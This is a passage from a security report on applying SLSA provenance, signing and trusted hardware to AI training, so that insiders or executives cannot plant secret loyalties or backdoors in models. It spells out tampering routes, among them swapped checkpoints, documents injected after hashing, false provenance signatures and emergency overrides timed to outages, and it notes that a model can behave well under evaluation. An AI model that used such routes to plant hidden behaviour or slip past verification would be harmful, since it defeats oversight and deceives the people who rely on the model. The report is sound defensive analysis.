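An outside customer may never see the provenance, because it could reveal the company's data sources and methods. For such cases, SLSA offers a verification summary, a signed statement that a named verifier checked a file against a policy and found that it met a certain level. The customer then relies on the verifier's honesty and competence, and also has to confirm that the summary is for the model they asked for. Otherwise an insider could replace the company's newest model with an older one that has weaker safeguards, and supply the older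 model's valid summary.

### Changing what the verifier expects

An insider who cannot forge provenance may be able to edit the expectations instead, for example by adding their own repository to the list of approved ones. A malicious package built from that repository would have genuine and accurate provenance, and the verifier would accept the package because its repository was on the list.

The insider could do the same with a model in several ways. They could approve a second data list that contains some extra documents, or add the data mixture to the list of external parameters that SLSA allows verifiers to ignore. The most powerful change would be to add their own key to the roots of trust, since they could then sign provenance for any model. SLSA's entry on altered expectations does not mention the roots of trust, but they need at least as much protection as the expectations.

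SLSA's threat list calls for these changes to be authorised, for example through two-party review. Its verification chapter is less firm, recommending "some protection" against a single person making them, such as two-party control or asking consumers to accept each change.

The simplest way for a company to follow this advice would be to keep the expectations and the roots of trust in a repository that meets Source L4. The repository's history would also expose anyone who added an entry and removed it soon after. At least one reviewer should come from outside the team that trains the model, because that team has deadlines and the most to gain from an exception. The verifier also has to read the file directly from the repository, not from a local copy that an engineer could edit. Even then, two-party review gives little protection against an executive to whom both reviewers report.

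### Binary Authorization for Borg

Google has enforced a check of this kind on its own software for years. Borg, the system that runs programs across Google's data centres, starts more than 4 billion containers a week, according to *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025). Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB) controls whether each job may start. Google designed BAB to guard against insiders and published its main ideas as SLSA in 2021.

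Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, explains how it works. Every service has an identity, which it uses to get access to data and to other services, and a policy that sets out which code and configuration may run under that identity. By default, the policy has three requirements:

- Google must be able to trace the program back to readable source code, which it keeps for at least 18 months.
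- The code must come from a set place in the company's repository, which generally means that a second engineer has reviewed it.
- Any settings supplied at launch must have gone through the same review.

When someone tries to start a job, Borg's central controller checks with BAB whether the job meets the policy. If it does, the controller issues the cryptographic credentials the job needs to prove its identity. Otherwise, the job does not start, even if the person who submitted it has permission to run that service. Changing the policy requires a reviewed code change, which is the protection SLSA recommends for expectations. BAB also rechecks running jobs at least once a day and notifies the owners of any that no longer comply.

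In an emergency, an engineer can use a flag to override the check and run code that nobody has reviewed. Google allows this because restoring a broken service comes first, and because BAB itself might fail and block every deployment. The engineer has to give a reason, which BAB logs with a reference to a snapshot of the code. BAB also alerts the central security team and the team that owns the service. Google's description does not mention a second approver. With the override, the check no longer prevents unreviewed code from running, and misuse is detected only if someone reads the alert and doubts the explanation. An insider could wait for a real outage, when an emergency deployment would attract the least suspicion.

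A policy can also be looser. Services that handle no sensitive data may run without BAB, and other services can get an approved exception in rare cases. Google adds that human review before deployment does not suit some work, "notably iterative development of machine learning code", and that it uses other controls there, which it does not describe. BAB is the best-known system of this kind, and this exception covers part of the work that matters most for this report.

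If a serving program fetches its model's weights from storage after it starts, checking the program does not verify the weights. To extend the check to the model, the reviewed configuration would have to contain the approved model's hash, and the program would have to compare it with the file's hash before loading the file.

Lees and Chuvakin write that when Google introduced BAB, it only monitored violations at first, and its operations team ended up spending more time fixing problems than preventing them. Google now usually enforces BAB on new projects from the beginning, after a short trial to check the rules. AI developers that plan to add provenance later may have the same trouble.

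### Signatures and provenance

Most of the tools that exist for models produce signatures, which are easier to make than provenance and prove much less. CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of claim, each of which a named party signs:

| Claim | Example for the legal model | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | The company released file e90b | How anyone made the file |
| Provenance | The release cluster made e90b from 7c2e with the approved converter | Whether the inputs were good |
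| Property | Model 7c2e scored 91% on a legal exam | Whether the test was sound, and whether the result applies to another file |

If an insider swaps the checkpoint before the company signs it, the signature will still be valid. Customers can use the signature to confirm that they have the file the company released, which protects them against a dishonest download site but not against the company's staff. Provenance could expose the swap, because the hashes would lead back to a checkpoint with no approved origin.

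Under CoSAI's approach, consumers decide whose claims to believe and withdraw their trust if a claim proves false. This works when someone eventually discovers the false claim, but it deters less when the claim conceals a secret loyalty that people may never notice.

Even complete provenance supports only narrow claims. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) warns against automatically treating a signed SLSA attestation as proof that a system is safe or that an authorized human approved it.

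The design in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* accepts such attestations as evidence of where a file came from, but requires separate justification for any other claim about the file.

### What exists for models

In a 2023 post on its security blog, Google proposed treating a training run as a build and the training data as a dependency, and argued that SLSA needed no special extensions for machine learning. It also released experimental tools for smaller models, described as a proof of concept in the project description that Sigstore hosts. The project's examples use GitHub Actions or Google's cloud to train a model on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny labelled pictures, and generate provenance for it. Google recommended ordinary build services only for training that needs no specialised chips, which excludes large language models.

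According to *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), Google was adopting SLSA's format for its own models by April 2024. The signed record ties each model to the service account that trained it, which belongs to a program rather than a person. Google planned to check all its models against the expected keys, so that an insider could not overwrite any weights without detection. This check would catch the swapped checkpoint in the example above, but not a bad data set.

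Chaudhuri and colleagues were frank about the difficulty of reaching the higher build levels. Training takes a long time, uses a lot of resources and is hard to isolate. It often consists of improvised steps that no central configuration records, and many training libraries let engineers load new data or code into a run that is already under way. They describe three ways to collect provenance:

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
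|---|---|---|
| Explicit logging | The libraries that load data and save checkpoints record each use | Some program may read or write a file another way |
| Harvesting logs | Software reconstructs the history from low-level records of file access | It is hard to match those records to particular models and data sets |
| Sandbox | Each job declares its inputs and outputs, and the system blocks everything else | The whole organisation has to run its work this way |

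The sandbox is the only one of the three that prevents an undeclared input, and Chaudhuri and colleagues call it the ideal. In 2024, Google was exploring the use of its existing access logs. Its records of training data did not yet protect the data's integrity, and it had not decided how detailed they should be. Recording only a data set's address would take few resources. Recording every example cryptographically would let an investigator check whether a model had trained on a particular document, such as one discovered to have been planted.

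Signing has advanced faster. OpenSSF's working group on AI released a tool for it in April 2025. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool as a first step and recommends signing a model during training and checking the signature at every later use, including when the model becomes the starting point for another. A model usually consists of many files, so the format lists a hash of each one and the signature covers the whole list. This prevents someone from combining genuine weights with an altered configuration file. The format has room for information about training data and hardware, but *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) leaves that for later.

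The signer can be a person or a training job. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends giving the job a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model, and recording the signature in a public log. Binding the signature to the job gives some evidence of where the model came from, but Sigstore still describes trusted provenance for machine learning as a future step.

Some large distributors have adopted signing. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to CoSAI, and has built signing into its publishing process. OpenSSF describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, that signs models automatically on upload. Signing at upload is convenient, but it cannot reveal tampering that happened between training and upload.

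Release checks that cover more than signatures are still mostly proposals. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) would have a company bind claims about data, code, settings and test results to a model's hash, then allow, quarantine or block the model depending on the evidence. They had not yet tested the design, and they acknowledge that it might not detect a subtle backdoor.

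Outsiders cannot easily tell how far the leading AI developers apply this to their own models in 2026, because a company can keep its provenance internal. Google's 2024 account is unusually detailed, but it describes work in progress. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, from May 2025, lists two-party authorisation for access to model weights, stricter management of changes, and controls that allow only approved programs to run on staff computers. Anthropic chose these measures mainly to stop outsiders from stealing the weights. If the two-party rule also covers writing to the weight files, it would make a checkpoint harder to swap, but it would not produce a record of how the company made the model.

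Customers of a closed model are in a weaker position than people who download one, because they only send questions to the company's servers and have no weights file to hash. The company makes the model, writes the expectations and runs the verifier, so the check is only as reliable as the people who administer those systems.

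## What platform administrators can do and what limits them

On an AI developer's training cluster, the platform administrators would include the engineers who run the job scheduler, storage and network, and whoever manages staff accounts. If the developer rents its machines, some of the cloud provider's employees are administrators too.

### Four powers and one training run

SLSA assumes that administrators have four powers, any one of which would be enough to plant a secret loyalty. The table applies each power to the legal model from the previous section, which the company fine-tuned from checkpoint a1f3 on data list d05b.

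| Power | How the administrator could use it | What the provenance would show |
|---|---|---|
| Run any code on the platform | Change the program that launches jobs, so that it adds 400 documents after the control plane has hashed the data | The approved code, checkpoint and data list |
| Read and alter network traffic | Replace some documents on their way from storage to the training machines | The approved code, checkpoint and data list |
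| Use the control plane's keys | Train the model somewhere else and sign provenance for the result | Whatever the administrator chose to write |
| Log in to build environments | Overwrite part of the model in memory between two training steps | The approved inputs, with the hash of the altered model as the output |

In all four cases the verifier gets a genuine signature, a matching hash and the expected parameters, so it accepts the model.

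Some of these powers are easier to take away than others. If the storage system and the training machines authenticate everything they send each other, a network engineer can no longer swap documents in transit, although someone who manages the authentication keys still can. Misuse of signing keys is harder to prevent. A hardware security module, which signs data without releasing the key, stops an administrator from copying the key. But the module signs whatever the control plane submits, so an administrator who can change the control plane's code can still get a false statement signed.

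SLSA's list also doesn't separate what administrators can do alone from what they can do only with a colleague's approval. An early version of SLSA's assessment guidance contains a note to "maybe differentiate between unilateral and non-unilateral privileges", but version 1.2 still has a single list. This distinction is probably the most useful thing to know about an administrator. An engineer who can push new control plane code alone is much more dangerous than one who needs a second person to approve it, but both fit the same profile.

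Administrators of the source control system have comparable powers. In one SLSA example, an employee of a hosting service sends a malicious version of the source to one particular build system and the normal version to everyone else. At an AI developer, reviewers could inspect the approved training code while the cluster ran different code. A cluster that requests code by its cryptographic hash can detect the substitution, as long as its own administrators are honest. In another example, the employee adds a backdoor to the hosting software that lets chosen users skip the review rules. Anyone could then read the bad change in the repository, but the system's records would show that the rules had been in force.

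### What the signature is still good for

Even when a platform administrator is dishonest, Build L3 provenance still makes tampering by an ordinary researcher unlikely. Anyone investigating a secret loyalty could therefore concentrate on the declared inputs and the people with privileged access.

It also commits the platform to a testable claim. If the fine-tuning run was deterministic, an auditor could repeat it from a1f3 and d05b, and if any of the attacks in the table had occurred, the auditor's hash would almost certainly differ from the platform's. The auditor would need an independent copy of the inputs and machines that the same administrator couldn't reach.

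Without such a test, the provenance gives a verifier no reason to believe that the administrators did not interfere with the run. Any grounds for believing that depend on facts about the platform, such as how many people have access, what each can do alone, and whether anybody reads the logs. A release check like Google's Binary Authorization for Borg has the same limitation, because it has its own administrators.

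### The rules in version 0.1

Version 0.1 tried to settle some of these facts by rule. At its top level, SLSA 4, it had three "common requirements" for every trusted system in the supply chain, including source control and distribution as well as the build platform. According to SLSA, they were:

- **Security:** the system had to meet a baseline standard against compromise. The drafters had not chosen one, but listed topics such as patching and secure boot and suggested NIST 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls.
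- **Access:** all physical and remote access had to be rare and logged, and several people had to approve it.
- **Superusers:** only a small number of administrators could override the guarantees, and a second administrator had to approve each override.

The access rule applied to anyone who touched the machines, including technicians who replaced disks, while the superuser rule applied to the few people who could turn off the protections.

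Reducing the number of administrators and requiring a second approval work much better together than apart. Suppose each administrator independently has a 1% chance of being willing to tamper with a model. If any administrator can act alone, the chance that at least one is willing is about 87% with 200 administrators and about 10% with 10. If an override needs two willing administrators, the chance that the group contains them is about 60% with 200 administrators and 0.4% with 10. These figures overstate the risk by assuming that willing administrators can find each other, and understate it by assuming that an honest one never approves a bad request by mistake. They also assume that administrators act independently, which is false if two are following an executive's orders.

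The superuser rule would apply to a training cluster almost unchanged. The access rule would be harder to follow, because engineers log in whenever hardware fails. To make logins rare, a developer would need software that automatically removes a faulty machine from the run, reinstalls it and puts it back. That software would have administrator privileges, so its code would need at least as much review as the training code.

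A company would also have to make sure that the two approvals come from two different people. Version 0.1 barred anyone from using a second identity to approve their own source code change. The superuser rule had no such wording, although the people who manage staff accounts are among the most likely to be able to create an account for a fictitious colleague.

Version 0.1 was stricter about deletion too. Only trusted platform administrators could remove anything from a repository's history, and they had to follow a set policy and get two-party approval. Other people could not do so, however many of them approved. Version 1.2 only recommends involving a second person. A developer that has to delete personal details from its training data would do better to copy the older rule.

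The SLSA level 4 requirements did not support the claim, in an early overview of the specification, that "insider threats are ruled out". Two colluding administrators could satisfy every rule, as could one who deceived the other. Nobody had written the security baseline or defined "rare" and "small number". The ban on network access during a hermetic build was best effort and did not have to stop a determined adversary. The overview's more modest claim, that SLSA 4 gave a consumer a high degree of confidence that nobody had tampered with the software, is closer to what the rules supported. The specification was still in alpha, with a warning that levels 3 and 4 in particular might change.

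### Why version 1.0 dropped them

The release candidate for version 1.0 dropped the administrator rules as requirements. SLSA (2023) announced in February that it had removed the requirements specific to the old level 4 and moved some content from the common requirements into a list of prompts for evaluating a build system.

According to the announcement, SLSA was split into tracks because organisations had got no credit for progress in one area until they had made progress in all of them. That is a good reason to take rules about administrators out of the build levels, but it doesn't explain why those rules didn't get their own track.

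In the release notes for the final version 1.0, the maintainers describe it as "more stable and better defined than v0.1, but less ambitious". They deferred the source requirements, hermetic builds and the common requirements because they wanted to release something in a reasonable time. All three were also at significant risk of breaking changes to address concerns about version 0.1. The maintainers thought a small, stable base was worth more at that point than a larger one that might change after people had adopted it.

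The notes don't explain the concerns about the common requirements, but the wording of the old rules suggests that vagueness was one. A rule depended on "rare" access and a "small number" of people, so a company with 12 administrators might have passed under one reading and failed under another. Freezing that wording would have been risky because, from version 1.0 onwards, the maintainers committed to a new major version for any change that broke compatibility.

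The maintainers' stated reasons are about timing and stability. They did not say that administrators rarely abuse their access, or that the rules had failed to restrain them. Of the three things they deferred, only the source requirements have come back.

Build L1 to L3 roughly correspond to the old levels 1 to 3 without their source requirements. The rules on administrators were in old level 4, so readers who know the old scale may wrongly assume that Build L3, the highest current level, includes them.

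### Questions without a pass mark

Version 1.2 has one general requirement, that every platform follow industry best practice on security, including proper access controls, careful management of secrets and prompt fixes for known flaws. But SLSA treats the exact definition of a secure platform as outside its scope and refers readers to other standards, such as the CIS Critical Security Controls. Anything more specific about administrators appears only in the guidance for assessing platforms, as questions a consumer can ask.

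| Subject | Version 0.1, at SLSA 4 | Version 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the system | Rare, logged and approved by several people | How could an employee use privileged access to influence a build, and what would detect or prevent it? |
| Number of administrators | Only a small number may override the guarantees | Roughly how many employees have such access? |
| Overrides | A second administrator must approve | Two-person approval is an example of a possible control |
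| Baseline security | A standard still to be chosen | Industry best practice, without an exact definition |
| Who judges | Auditors, under a planned accreditation scheme | The operator itself or an outside auditor |

An AI developer's answers to some of the other questions would be revealing. One is whether the control plane ever fails to produce provenance for a completed build. On a training cluster the answer might well be yes, for instance when engineers rescue a crashed run by hand, and those runs deserve the closest look. Another is whether the operator can examine a compromised build environment afterwards. SLSA suggests keeping the base images indefinitely, but an administrator who changed only the contents of memory would leave no trace in them.

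Other questions cover where the operator stores its keys, which parts of the organisation can access them, how often it replaces them, and whether it has tested its plan for a stolen key. SLSA recommends signing methods that make a stolen key easier to detect, such as publishing each signature in a log. If the cluster's job records are separate from that log, an auditor can look for signatures that don't match any job. This check would not detect tampering with a real job, but it would expose an administrator who trained a model elsewhere and signed for it, unless they could also forge a job record.

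The operator also needs grounds for trusting the control plane's own software. SLSA gives provenance at Build L3 or above as an example of good evidence. That works well if a different platform built the control plane. If the platform built its own control plane, an administrator who had tampered with it once could make the altered version tamper with every later version and sign clean provenance each time.

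No answer to these questions fails automatically, because SLSA sets no maximum number of administrators and doesn't require a second approver. If 300 employees could log in to a cluster without anyone's approval and nobody read the logs, a consumer would be foolish to trust that cluster and could argue that it falls short of best practice, but the operator would have broken no specific rule.

The operator may also answer the questions itself. According to SLSA, it should publish the evidence for such a self-attestation online, but evidence it gives to a third-party auditor can stay private. Outsiders might therefore see more of the evidence behind a company's own claims than behind audited ones, although an auditor can check whether the answers are true. SLSA also says that certification should recur and that the results should be published. In its example of a small software team, the platform's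 implementer runs an annual penetration test, in which hired attackers look for weaknesses, and then certifies the platform without outside help.

Self-attestation makes some sense for a commercial build service, because its thousands of customers can read the answers and switch providers. When an AI developer runs its own cluster, the same company answers the questions and relies on the answers. The manager of the cluster team would be describing their own staff to another department, and neither the manager nor that department has much reason to publish an embarrassing number.

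SLSA's *Future directions* outlines a possible Platform Operations track, which could cover how operators protect a build or source platform while it is running. The track might include controls for approving, logging and auditing all physical and remote access to infrastructure, secrets and privileged debugging interfaces. The outline is a collection of early thoughts, and the common requirements of version 0.1 "may or may not" form the track's basis. An AI developer that wants such rules now would have to write its own, and could reasonably start with the two from version 0.1 and add specific numbers to them.

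### The draft Build Environment track

Another way to limit administrators is to have the machines produce evidence about themselves, so that a verifier depends less on how people behave. The Build track assumes full trust in the build platform and doesn't require anyone to check the environment in which a build runs. SLSA's Build Environment track, which is still a working draft, is meant to address this.

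A build environment starts as an image, a template that contains an operating system and tools. To create an environment, the platform uses the hypervisor, the software that divides a physical computer into virtual ones, to start a copy of the image. While the copy starts, the hypervisor or the hardware hashes each layer of software. In the draft, these hashes are called measurements, and a signed set of them is a quote. The control plane compares the quote with reference values signed by the image's producer. If an administrator has swapped the operating system, the values won't match.

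The build agent, a small program inside the environment, then signs a statement that ties the quote to the identifier of the build it is about to run. Without that statement, an administrator could show the quote from a clean machine and run the build on a different one.

The draft has three levels, which exclude different people.

| Level | What the system checks | Who signs the evidence | Whom it excludes | What stays trusted |
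|---|---|---|---|---|
| BuildEnv L1 | The provenance of the image, before the environment starts | The platform that built the image | Someone who alters the image between its creation and its use | The entire build platform and the computers it runs on |
| BuildEnv L2 | Also the boot software, operating system kernel, build agent and file system, as the environment starts | The hypervisor, through a virtual security chip | A build platform administrator who tries to enter or alter the environment | The control plane, the hypervisor and its operators, and the software in the image |
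| BuildEnv L3 | Also the start-up of the hypervisor | A physical chip | An administrator of the underlying computers | The control plane, the hardware and its maker, the software in the image, and anyone with physical access |

In the previous section's example, someone on the cluster team added an altered data-loading library to the standard machine image. If they edit the finished image in storage, L1 catches the change because the hash no longer matches the image's provenance. If they submit the altered library through the normal process for building images, the provenance is correct and the image passes at all three levels. To catch this, the company would also need two-party review of the image's source.

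L2 deals with an administrator who leaves the stored image alone but starts the environment with different boot software, or who tries to log in later. Cloud providers often install maintenance programs in an image that allow remote access, so L2 protects against logins only if whoever produces the image removes or disables these programs. The draft says the control plane should check this. At an AI developer, the engineers who rely on that access to diagnose a failing run may be the same people who produce the image.

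At L2, the verifier still trusts the hypervisor, and therefore everyone who administers it. L3 reduces that trust with a trusted execution environment, a protected mode in which the processor encrypts an environment's memory and checks that nothing outside has altered it. AMD and Intel sell processors that can do this for a whole virtual machine. The hardware signs the quote with a key that its manufacturer has certified, so someone with full control of the hypervisor should not be able to read or change the environment or forge its quote.

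The draft's requirements for L3 are looser than this description. Its threat discussion says that reaching L3 in practice takes an encrypted virtual machine of this kind, but a platform can also meet the formal requirement with a TPM, an ordinary security chip that records what software a computer started with. A TPM doesn't encrypt memory, so it wouldn't stop a hypervisor administrator from altering a model during training. A verifier would have to find out which of the two a platform used.

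### The control plane stays trusted

The draft is inconsistent about the people who run the build platform. Its overview says that L2 focuses on tampering through the control plane and that the evidence holds up "even in the face of a build platform-level adversary". But a later note says that the control plane is trusted at both L2 and L3 because it verifies the quotes. An administrator who can change the control plane could make it accept a bad quote. They could also send a false build request to a clean machine without tampering with the quotes.

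According to the draft, removing that trust would require letting tenants check the quotes through a third party, ensuring that the control plane has no back door into the environment, and addressing the risk of false inputs. A proposed revision of SLSA's *Build Environment track* states the limit more plainly. It describes L2 as focused on tampering during the environment's lifecycle, lists the control plane and the build agent as trusted at every level, and puts any reduction of trust in the control plane out of scope.

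For the legal model, even L3 would remove only some of an administrator's powers. They could no longer log in and overwrite the weights, or change them by running code on the host machine. They could still use the control plane's key to sign for a model trained elsewhere, unless the verifier also required the quote. They could probably still replace documents on their way to the cluster, because the measurements cover the software loaded at startup but not the data that arrives later. The approved training code could close that gap by hashing each file inside the protected environment before using it.

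Platforms often start environments in advance and keep them in a pool until a build arrives, which gives an administrator time to alter one after its check. The proposed revision also improves on the draft by having the control plane verify each environment before it enters the pool and again before it receives a build. A second improvement, at L3, would require the finished provenance to include the results of the earlier checks, so that a verifier could find them in one place.

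Much of the track doesn't fit large training runs yet. It applies only to hosted platforms that use virtual machines or containers, and leaves jobs that run directly on the hardware to a future version. Its section on distributed builds contains only the word "TODO", although a large training run is a distributed build over thousands of machines. The evidence also mostly covers how an environment started, so it provides less assurance about a month-long run than about a ten-minute one. The drafters may add an L4 with hardware checks during the build.

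The BuildEnv levels are not part of version 1.2. They are in a draft that carries a notice that it may be modified, replaced or discarded at any time, so a platform that advertises a BuildEnv level is claiming to meet requirements that could change.

### Trusted hardware for ordinary builds

Researchers have already built systems that go further than the draft in removing the need to trust the platform. *Attestable Builds* (2025), by Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues in a Cambridge-led team, describes a system that runs software builds inside trusted execution environments. The tenant's build steps run in a sandbox within the protected environment, so a malicious step can't interfere with the part that produces the evidence. The hardware then attests that a specific snapshot of source code went in and a specific file came out. Anyone can check this attestation almost immediately, without repeating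 the build or trusting the operator of the host machine.

The protection added 42 seconds of start-up time per build and made the builds themselves 14% longer. The prototype could build large programs such as the Clang compiler without changes to their source or build scripts. This is a clear advantage over verified reproducible builds, which often take a lot of work to set up.

For training, the start-up delay would be trivial, and the 14% overhead might be tolerable for a short round of post-training. But the measurements come from compiling ordinary software on ordinary processors, so they are a better guide to the overhead of protecting the small programs around a model, such as the converter, the data filters and the control plane. A developer could run those programs inside protected environments now and leave the main training run for later. This would make it harder for an administrator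 to tamper with the programs that every model passes through.

Atlas, a prototype from Intel, applies the same idea to machine learning. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) designed it to record where data sets and models came from and what each stage of a pipeline did to them, from training to deployment. It combines trusted hardware with transparency logs, which are public or shared records that nobody can change undetected. The hardware makes it harder for the operator to falsify a record when a stage runs, and the log makes it harder to replace the record afterwards. Atlas also keeps the data and the model confidential, which matters to companies that would refuse to publish either. Its two case studies show that existing open-source tools can produce such a chain of records, but not how Atlas would behave on a cluster with thousands of chips.

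### Confidential computing on graphics chips

Large models train on GPUs, so protecting only the CPUs would leave the weights exposed for most of the run. Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs have a confidential computing mode, in which the GPU proves its identity and configuration to the protected environment and then exchanges only encrypted data with it. Someone who controls the host machine should not be able to see anything useful or change the weights without being detected.

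The difficulty is communication between chips. When many chips train one model, each works on different text, and after every step they combine their results so that all of them make the same update. They usually do this by passing partial sums around a ring. In confidential mode, the sender must encrypt and authenticate everything that leaves its package, and the receiver must check and decrypt it, at every hop. Lee, Wang and colleagues measured the effect in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025). With only four chips, a training step took on average 8 times as long as without protection, and 41.6 times in the worst case. The slowdown grew with the number of chips.

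At 8 times the duration, OPEN-1B's training would have taken more than seven months.

Protection should slow newer hardware much less. Nvidia has built encryption into the direct links between its Blackwell chips and says it barely affects throughput. If that holds for training, the slowdown within a group of linked chips largely disappears. A large run also sends data between groups over an ordinary network, which needs protection too, and it constantly reads and writes checkpoints. An administrator could use a single unprotected storage server to swap a checkpoint while the run is paused, unless the protected environment checks the checkpoint's hash when the run resumes.

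Post-training, which uses fewer chips for less time, is again the more promising place to start.

### Physical access to the machines

Trusted hardware is weakest against someone who can open the computer. In 2025 and 2026, researchers published physical attacks that defeated some of the processors used for confidential computing. Such attacks are mostly out of scope for these products, and also for the draft Build Environment track. SLSA lists physical access and side channels (leaks through things like timing or power use) as accepted risks at L3.

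The consequences extend beyond the opened machine. An attacker who recovers a processor's signing key could produce genuine-looking quotes for an environment that never ran, and a verifier that accepts quotes from any authentic chip would accept them. The verifier could accept quotes only from a list of machines in the cluster, but this helps only if the compromised machine isn't on the list.

How much physical access matters depends on who runs the data centre. Confidential computing was developed largely for customers who rent machines from a cloud provider and want protection from its staff. These customers worry mainly about remote administrators, because few of the provider's employees have physical access to the right computer, and those who do may not know whose work it is running. When an AI developer has its own data centres, its technicians have a reason to open the machines every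 day, and they work for the company whose model the hardware is supposed to protect. If a partner runs the data centre, the partner's technicians have the same access, and the partner may have its own interest in how the model behaves.

The access rule in version 0.1 covered physical as well as remote access, so it would have applied here. A company could follow it by locking the machines in cages, requiring two people from different teams to open a cage, and recording each visit. It could also keep any machine that someone has opened out of release runs until another team has inspected it. The company would again have to trust guards, inspectors and record keepers, but a dishonest administrator would have to get past them as well as the hardware.

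## When the attacker is an executive of the company

A platform administrator can tamper with a model because they control the machines. An executive may have no special access to any machine, but they hire the administrators, set the reviewers' pay and decide what the company wants its model to do. SLSA has detailed rules for accounts and machines but almost nothing about this kind of authority.

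### One company in every role

SLSA protects the producer's intent, and it leaves the organisation that owns the source repository to define that intent. The same organisation chooses the process for changing the code and runs the controls that enforce it. At an AI developer that organisation is the company, and executives speak for the company. An engineer who slips a hidden instruction into the training data is plainly acting against the producer. If the chief executive orders the same instruction to be inserted, it is much harder to tell whether the order violates the producer's intent or changes it.

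SLSA also relies on a separation of roles. In open-source software, the tenant is often a volunteer, the platform administrator an employee of a company like GitHub, the producer a project's maintainers, and the verifier a bank that wants to install the package. None of them can give orders to the others.

At an AI developer, the researcher who submits a training run, the engineers who maintain the cluster, the security staff who keep the expectations and the manager who runs the release check may work in four departments. The heads of all four may report to the same person. SLSA describes use within a single company as the easiest case because "there is no need to transfer trust across organizational boundaries". That is convenient for a company worried about its junior staff, but those boundaries would also make an attack by an executive harder.

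Build L2 relies partly on employees' fear of being fired, which is a weaker deterrent for an executive who decides whom to fire. A board can still dismiss a chief executive, and an executive with a large shareholding could lose a fortune if the attack were discovered. But the board has to learn of the attack first, and much of its information comes from the executive's own staff. A reviewer who refuses an executive's order risks being fired, so the same fear could lead them to break the rules.

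The legal risk is also uncertain. According to Banerjee and Aarne, the US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. Prosecutors would probably handle other cases under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, but as far as Banerjee and Aarne know, nobody has tested that law on an employee who used legitimate access to subvert a model. An executive who can approve their own access would presumably be even harder to prosecute.

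According to its stated scope, SLSA does not cover organisations that deliberately make malicious software (threat A), but it can reduce insider risk within an organisation that the consumer trusts. This leaves a gap when the attacker is an executive, because an executive is an insider whose conduct largely determines whether the organisation deserves that trust.

### Authorised changes and covert ones

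Executives routinely direct how their companies' models behave, and most of this is legitimate. A chief executive might decide that the assistant should recommend the company's products or take a particular position on a contested political question. Users may dislike the decision, but it is not tampering if the company made it openly and followed its own process.

Whether the company authorised a change and whether the people it affects know about it are separate questions. SLSA's definition of integrity covers tampering and unauthorised modification, so a change that went through the proper process seems to satisfy it even if no user knows about the change. Banerjee and Aarne define the integrity of an AI system as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications". Under their definition, a hidden loyalty to the chief executive is a breach even if every head of department approved it.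 This definition is more useful when the attacker is an executive. It is also harder to check, because a signature can show who approved a change but not whom the company told.

Volkswagen, one of the precedents Banerjee and Aarne give for executive abuse, illustrates the difference. The company sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised official emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during them. Like SpySheriff, the fake anti-spyware program, this software could have met every SLSA requirement. The deception was in what the company told regulators and buyers. A model with a secret loyalty could work similarly, behaving well under evaluation and differently in use.

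Outsiders often can't tell an authorised change from a covert one by looking at a model's behaviour. In July 2025, users noticed that xAI's Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and resulted from the model having information about who made it. An open instruction from the company's leadership or a covert change by an employee who wanted to please Musk could have produced the same behaviour.

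Good records would help an investigator tell these explanations apart. An open instruction should appear in a reviewed prompt or behaviour specification, with the names of the people who approved it. A covert change to the prompt, like the one xAI reported in May 2025, should show up as a difference between the approved text and the text in use. The investigator would find neither if the behaviour was an accident, but might also find neither if somebody had deliberately put the preference into training examples that looked harmless.

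Banerjee and Aarne point out that organisations already enforce a kind of loyalty through editorial policies, content moderation and rules on what staff may say. They think the line between editorial standards and enforced loyalty is blurred even when humans do the work. An executive could exploit this by getting approval for a vaguely worded policy and then deciding privately what it means.

### Three ways an executive could act

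Suppose an AI developer meets Source L4 and Build L3, and a release check compares every model with expectations kept in a protected repository. How much these controls protect against an executive depends on whether the executive acts alone, recruits helpers or uses their formal authority.

An executive who acts alone, with an ordinary staff account and no technical privileges, will fail. In SLSA's terms they are an untrusted person, and any change they propose needs approval from two trusted people. Their rank doesn't affect the automated checks. The main danger is that the executive has more privileges than everyone assumes. For example, a founder who wrote some of the company's first code may still have the accounts they used for that work. The company should remove those accounts, since a chief executive rarely needs to merge code.

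An executive can do much more with the help of a few reviewers or administrators. Two dishonest reviewers can approve a harmful change to the source, and one dishonest platform administrator may be able to sign false provenance for the finished model.

In the third case, the executive changes the rules or the people who apply them, so nobody has to break a rule. The executive might take steps that companies also take for honest reasons, such as revising the behaviour specification, appointing new reviewers, adding another cluster to the verifier's list, or declaring a project so sensitive that only a handful of staff may see it.

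| Requirement | Executive alone | With a few helpers | Through formal authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-party review (Source L4) | Prevents | Only records who approved the change | Only records the approvals |
| Continuous enforcement of source rules (Source L3) | Prevents, because the executive cannot switch a rule off | Records the gap, unless a helper administers the source control system | Only records that the rule has changed |
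| Isolated builds and a protected signing key (Build L3) | Prevents | Prevents if the helpers are tenants; does nothing if one administers the platform | Does nothing, because the build is genuine |
| Provenance | Records any build the executive starts | Records the inputs, or whatever a dishonest administrator writes | Only records the inputs |
| Release check | Prevents | Prevents, unless helpers can falsify the provenance or change the expectations | Does nothing once the expectations match the order |
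| Limits on deleting history | Prevents | May record the deletion, possibly in a private log | May record the deletion, possibly in a private log |

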